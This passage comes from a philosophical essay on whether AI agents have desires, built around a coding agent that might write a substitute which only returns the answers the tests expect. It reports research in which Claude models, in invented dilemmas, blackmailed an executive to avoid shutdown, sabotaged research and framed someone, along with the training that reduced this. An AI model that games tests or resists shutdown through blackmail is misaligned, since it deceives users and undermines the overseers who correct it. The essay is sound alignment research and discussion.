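| The user says the tests no longer matter | carries on | stops | carries on |
| A colleague gets the tests passing | stops | stops | carries on |

A real model has many routines, and one of them may be "when the user says stop, stop". An experimenter should therefore check whether the model ends everything it was doing for the goal, including a background download and a temporary settings change. A learned reply to the word "stop" might end the conversation about the tests but leave the download running.

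The maze experiments give mixed evidence about a much smaller model. Arghal and colleagues found that rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly affect the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on particular layouts. But the model sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to unlock. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

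The coding agent's last step is also ambiguous. Its substitute could calculate dates properly, or it could just return the answers needed to pass the tests. An agent that wants the tests to pass could use either, but one that wants the program to work could use only the first. We can therefore learn more about an agent's goal from the means it passes over than from how many it tries.

### Libraries and librarians

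Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. They begin by defending it. Models write sentences that nobody has written before, but so would a very simple program that swaps names in a sentence, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is new, but its words and grammar come from people. The coding agent's substitute might be new in the same way.

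Lederman and Mahowald present a harder case. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. The reference would be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to him, but according to bibliotechnism, the model has no intentions.

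Whether a language model has intentions depends on what having them involves. Lederman and Mahowald consider interpretationism, a family of theories that includes Dennett's intentional stance. On these theories, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation is easy to use and makes accurate predictions across a wide range of circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing, because we can only tell when the apple wants to fall by watching it. If we say that a friend wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy some, that she will stop wanting it after several cups and that she may want it again tomorrow. The chatbot ELIZA might fool someone for an hour, but treating it as a lookup table explains its behaviour better because that also predicts its mistakes.

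Lederman and Mahowald argue that interpretationists have some reason to credit language models with desires. Crediting the coding agent with a desire makes it easy to work out what it will do about a missing package. Saying that it predicts one token after another may also be accurate, but nobody could use this to work out what it will do.

The argument is weaker against the rival description of the coding agent, though. The rule "when blocked, try an alternative" is as easy to use as the desire and predicts the same three steps. An interpretationist therefore has to compare how accurate the two descriptions are across many circumstances, which means testing the agent with the locked database and the helpful colleague. The answer might vary between models, or between tasks for one model.

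Lederman has since written with Simon Goldstein about what ChatGPT wants. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. The coding agent might meet the first condition without the second if it represented the project accurately but only reacted to error messages.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers agents that keep their memories in text files, as sentences about what they have observed and what they want. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that to want something is to have a sentence in an inner language that plays the right part in producing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* argues that these agents have desires by that standard, and that their inner language is English. Many coding agents keep a to-do list, and a line such as "get the tests passing" could guide behaviour like the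 errand robot's goal entry or have no effect, like the robot's unused log. The programmer can check which by editing the line and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

Other philosophers think models lack the intentions that conversation requires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have the right kinds. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disputes the conclusion about meaning but accepts that chatbots may well lack ordinary desires to express something. One reason is that the reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies, tracks the combined preferences of the people hired to rate replies, not the attitudes of the person using the chatbot. By contrast, Cappelen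 and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent.

On most accounts, intending to communicate means trying to affect what someone else thinks, but wanting the tests to pass doesn't require that. A coding agent could therefore lack the communicative intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind and still want the tests to pass, just as a cat can want to get through a door without meaning anything by scratching at it.

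### Does it matter how the model learned?

Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. A supervised system learns to match provided answers, while a reinforcement learning system acts and receives rewards that depend on the results. Butlin notes that both learn to give different outputs for different inputs, which is enough for agency on the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning shapes outputs according to what they are useful for, so it can produce a system that uses its outputs to change the situations it will face next.

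Language models usually go through both text prediction and reinforcement learning. While a model learns to predict text, its guess has no effect on the next word, which is already fixed in the training text. When a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests, its actions affect what happens next. Installing a package changes what it sees on the next run, and an early step can earn its reward much later. On Butlin's view, we would expect reinforcement learning to turn a model that wasn't an agent into one.

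But this doesn't show whether a desire or a learned routine produces the behavior. The routine "when blocked, try an alternative" often leads to a reward, so reinforcement learning would strengthen it, just as food strengthened the habits of Hull's rats. An agent that predicts the results of its actions before choosing one is more plausibly acting for a reason, but earning rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent makes such predictions.

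On Butlin's distinction, whether a model counts as an agent also depends on its history. A company could record thousands of sessions by an agent trained with rewards and use supervised learning to train a second model to imitate them. If the imitation were perfect, both models would try the other source and write the substitute, yet only the first would seem to count as an agent. This resembles McDermott's claim that a table written by actors has no mind even if a compiled table with the same rows has one.

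The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2025 that researchers try to read such attitudes from a model's internal workings. He called this propositional interpretability, because researchers would be looking for attitudes to propositions, such as the belief that a package is missing or the desire that the tests pass. Ideally, it would produce a running log of everything a system believes and wants. If the coding agent's log showed a desire for the tests to pass, and that desire disappeared when a colleague fixed the problem, researchers would not have to guess from the agent's behaviour what it had wanted.

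Researchers would first need to know what makes an internal state a desire. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) proposes that a belief is a part of the model's state that reflects what an agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but very useful for predicting what the agent will do. The errand robot's goal entry fits this definition of a desire well, since the robot's errand can't be inferred from the doors. Unfortunately, the unused log fits too. The coding agent's goal doesn't fit neatly, because it came from the programmer's message, which the agent observed.

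*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method in which researchers list what beliefs, desires and intentions typically do, then classify an internal state by which list it matches. The paper argues that this method can't succeed without evidence about behaviour. For example, a state might push the agent towards passing tests in the ten short tasks that researchers tried, but do something else in a week-long project. Reading a model's internals therefore supplements tests like the one with the locked database but doesn't replace them.

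### Whose goals are they?

The people who wrote the training text had desires. Somewhere in it, a programmer who wanted her tests to pass describes spending an evening looking for a missing package. When the coding agent writes "Let me try another source", perhaps it only conveys her persistence, as a letter can convey its writer's anger.

But she never wanted this test suite to pass, and may never have heard of the project. A bibliotechnist could reply that the model's persistence comes from people like her and its aim comes from the current user, just as the sentence about Plato took its grammar from one place and its name from another. The goal would then belong to the user.

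Lederman and Mahowald consider a similar reply, that the name "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the user intends the model's new name to refer to somebody. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, although no user would have intended anything. Similarly, if random characters happened to spell out a request to fix the tests, the coding agent would go through the same steps even though no user wanted the result. The user's desire normally explains why the request arrived, but it doesn't explain why the agent tries again after an error. The same difficulty arose with the list robot, which went on fetching the cup after its owner stopped wanting it. A determined bibliotechnist can still answer that nobody wants the tests to pass in the random case, and the example doesn't refute that answer.

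Another version of the objection attributes the goals to a character rather than to the model. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) treats people's dealings with chatbots as make-believe. On such a view, the coding agent wants the tests to pass only in the sense that Hamlet wants revenge, and the model is merely the medium that presents the character.

Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour depends on the part it is playing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models act in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI could use an executive's affair to blackmail him before he shuts it down. In another, about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less when the AI in the story was named Claude than when it had another name, although it still misbehaved quite often. The researchers suspect that the model treats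 such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverts to how AIs behave in science fiction. After further training, models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think.

Unlike a stage sword fight in Hamlet, however, the coding agent's performance has effects outside the fiction, since its substitute is still on the disk when the conversation ends. The action-based theory attributes desires according to what a system is disposed to bring about, and a system that plays a persistent programmer well enough is disposed to make tests pass. An actor also has desires of his own that explain why he plays Hamlet and when he goes home. If the model has no such desires, there is nobody behind the character whose desires could be the real ones. If it does, they should stay the same when the character changes, and an experimenter could check this by giving the coding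 agent a different name and personality and repeating the test with the colleague.

### One aim or many trained responses?

Companies try to train their models to have lasting aims, such as being honest and not undermining the people who oversee them. On the common-cause view, it matters whether this training changes one state that governs the model's behavior in many situations or teaches it a separate response to each.

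When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for chatbots, but when the models could read emails and take actions, they sometimes resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mostly to the gap in the training. Much the same would happen if a builder corrected the list robot's rows for door A and forgot the rows for the other doors.

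They first tried to close the gap with about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test dilemmas, and in which the AI always resisted temptation. This helped surprisingly little, but examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. In a third set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three test dilemmas about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

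| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 22% |
| similar dilemmas, the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, the AI resists and gives reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| more of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations, even though the last two rows look equally good. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on an older version of those audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. Training a model instead on documents about those values and on stories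 of AIs behaving well cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had better results. They had AI agents devise training against ten faults, such as deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also reduced the fault in longer conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not used. But going from not deceiving people in one set of conversations to not deceiving them in another requires less generalization than going from giving good advice to acting well.

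If a model pursues an aim only in situations like those in training, the aim resembles the list robot's rows. If training on advice also changes how a model acts when it has tools, that looks more like a change to the errand robot's goal entry, because giving advice and taking action have little in common on the surface. Still, training can adjust billions of parameters at once, so it might have changed many separate responses in the same direction, which would be like reprinting the list robot's whole table. To tell which happened, researchers would have to find the state that changed and alter it alone, as they did when they replaced France with China.

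A model that generalizes poorly may still want something. A boy who learns not to ask for sweets in front of his grandmother may want them as much as ever, and his asking everywhere else is good evidence that he does. Similarly, training on cases like the test could teach a model to hold back in familiar scenarios without changing some other aim. Good generalization mainly shows that the model refrains from something in many situations. Even a perfect score would leave open whether the model was pursuing anything, because refraining from blackmail is not the same as reaching a goal by varied means.

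The coding agent would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train it to advise programmers on why a substitute package should really work and not just pass the tests, without ever giving it a task where a package is missing. If it had acquired a single aim, it should write a substitute that handles dates the tests don't cover, point out a test that is wrong, and set aside its half-finished code when a colleague installs the real package. If it had only learned to write substitutes that really work, its responses to the wrong test and the newly installed package would probably not change.
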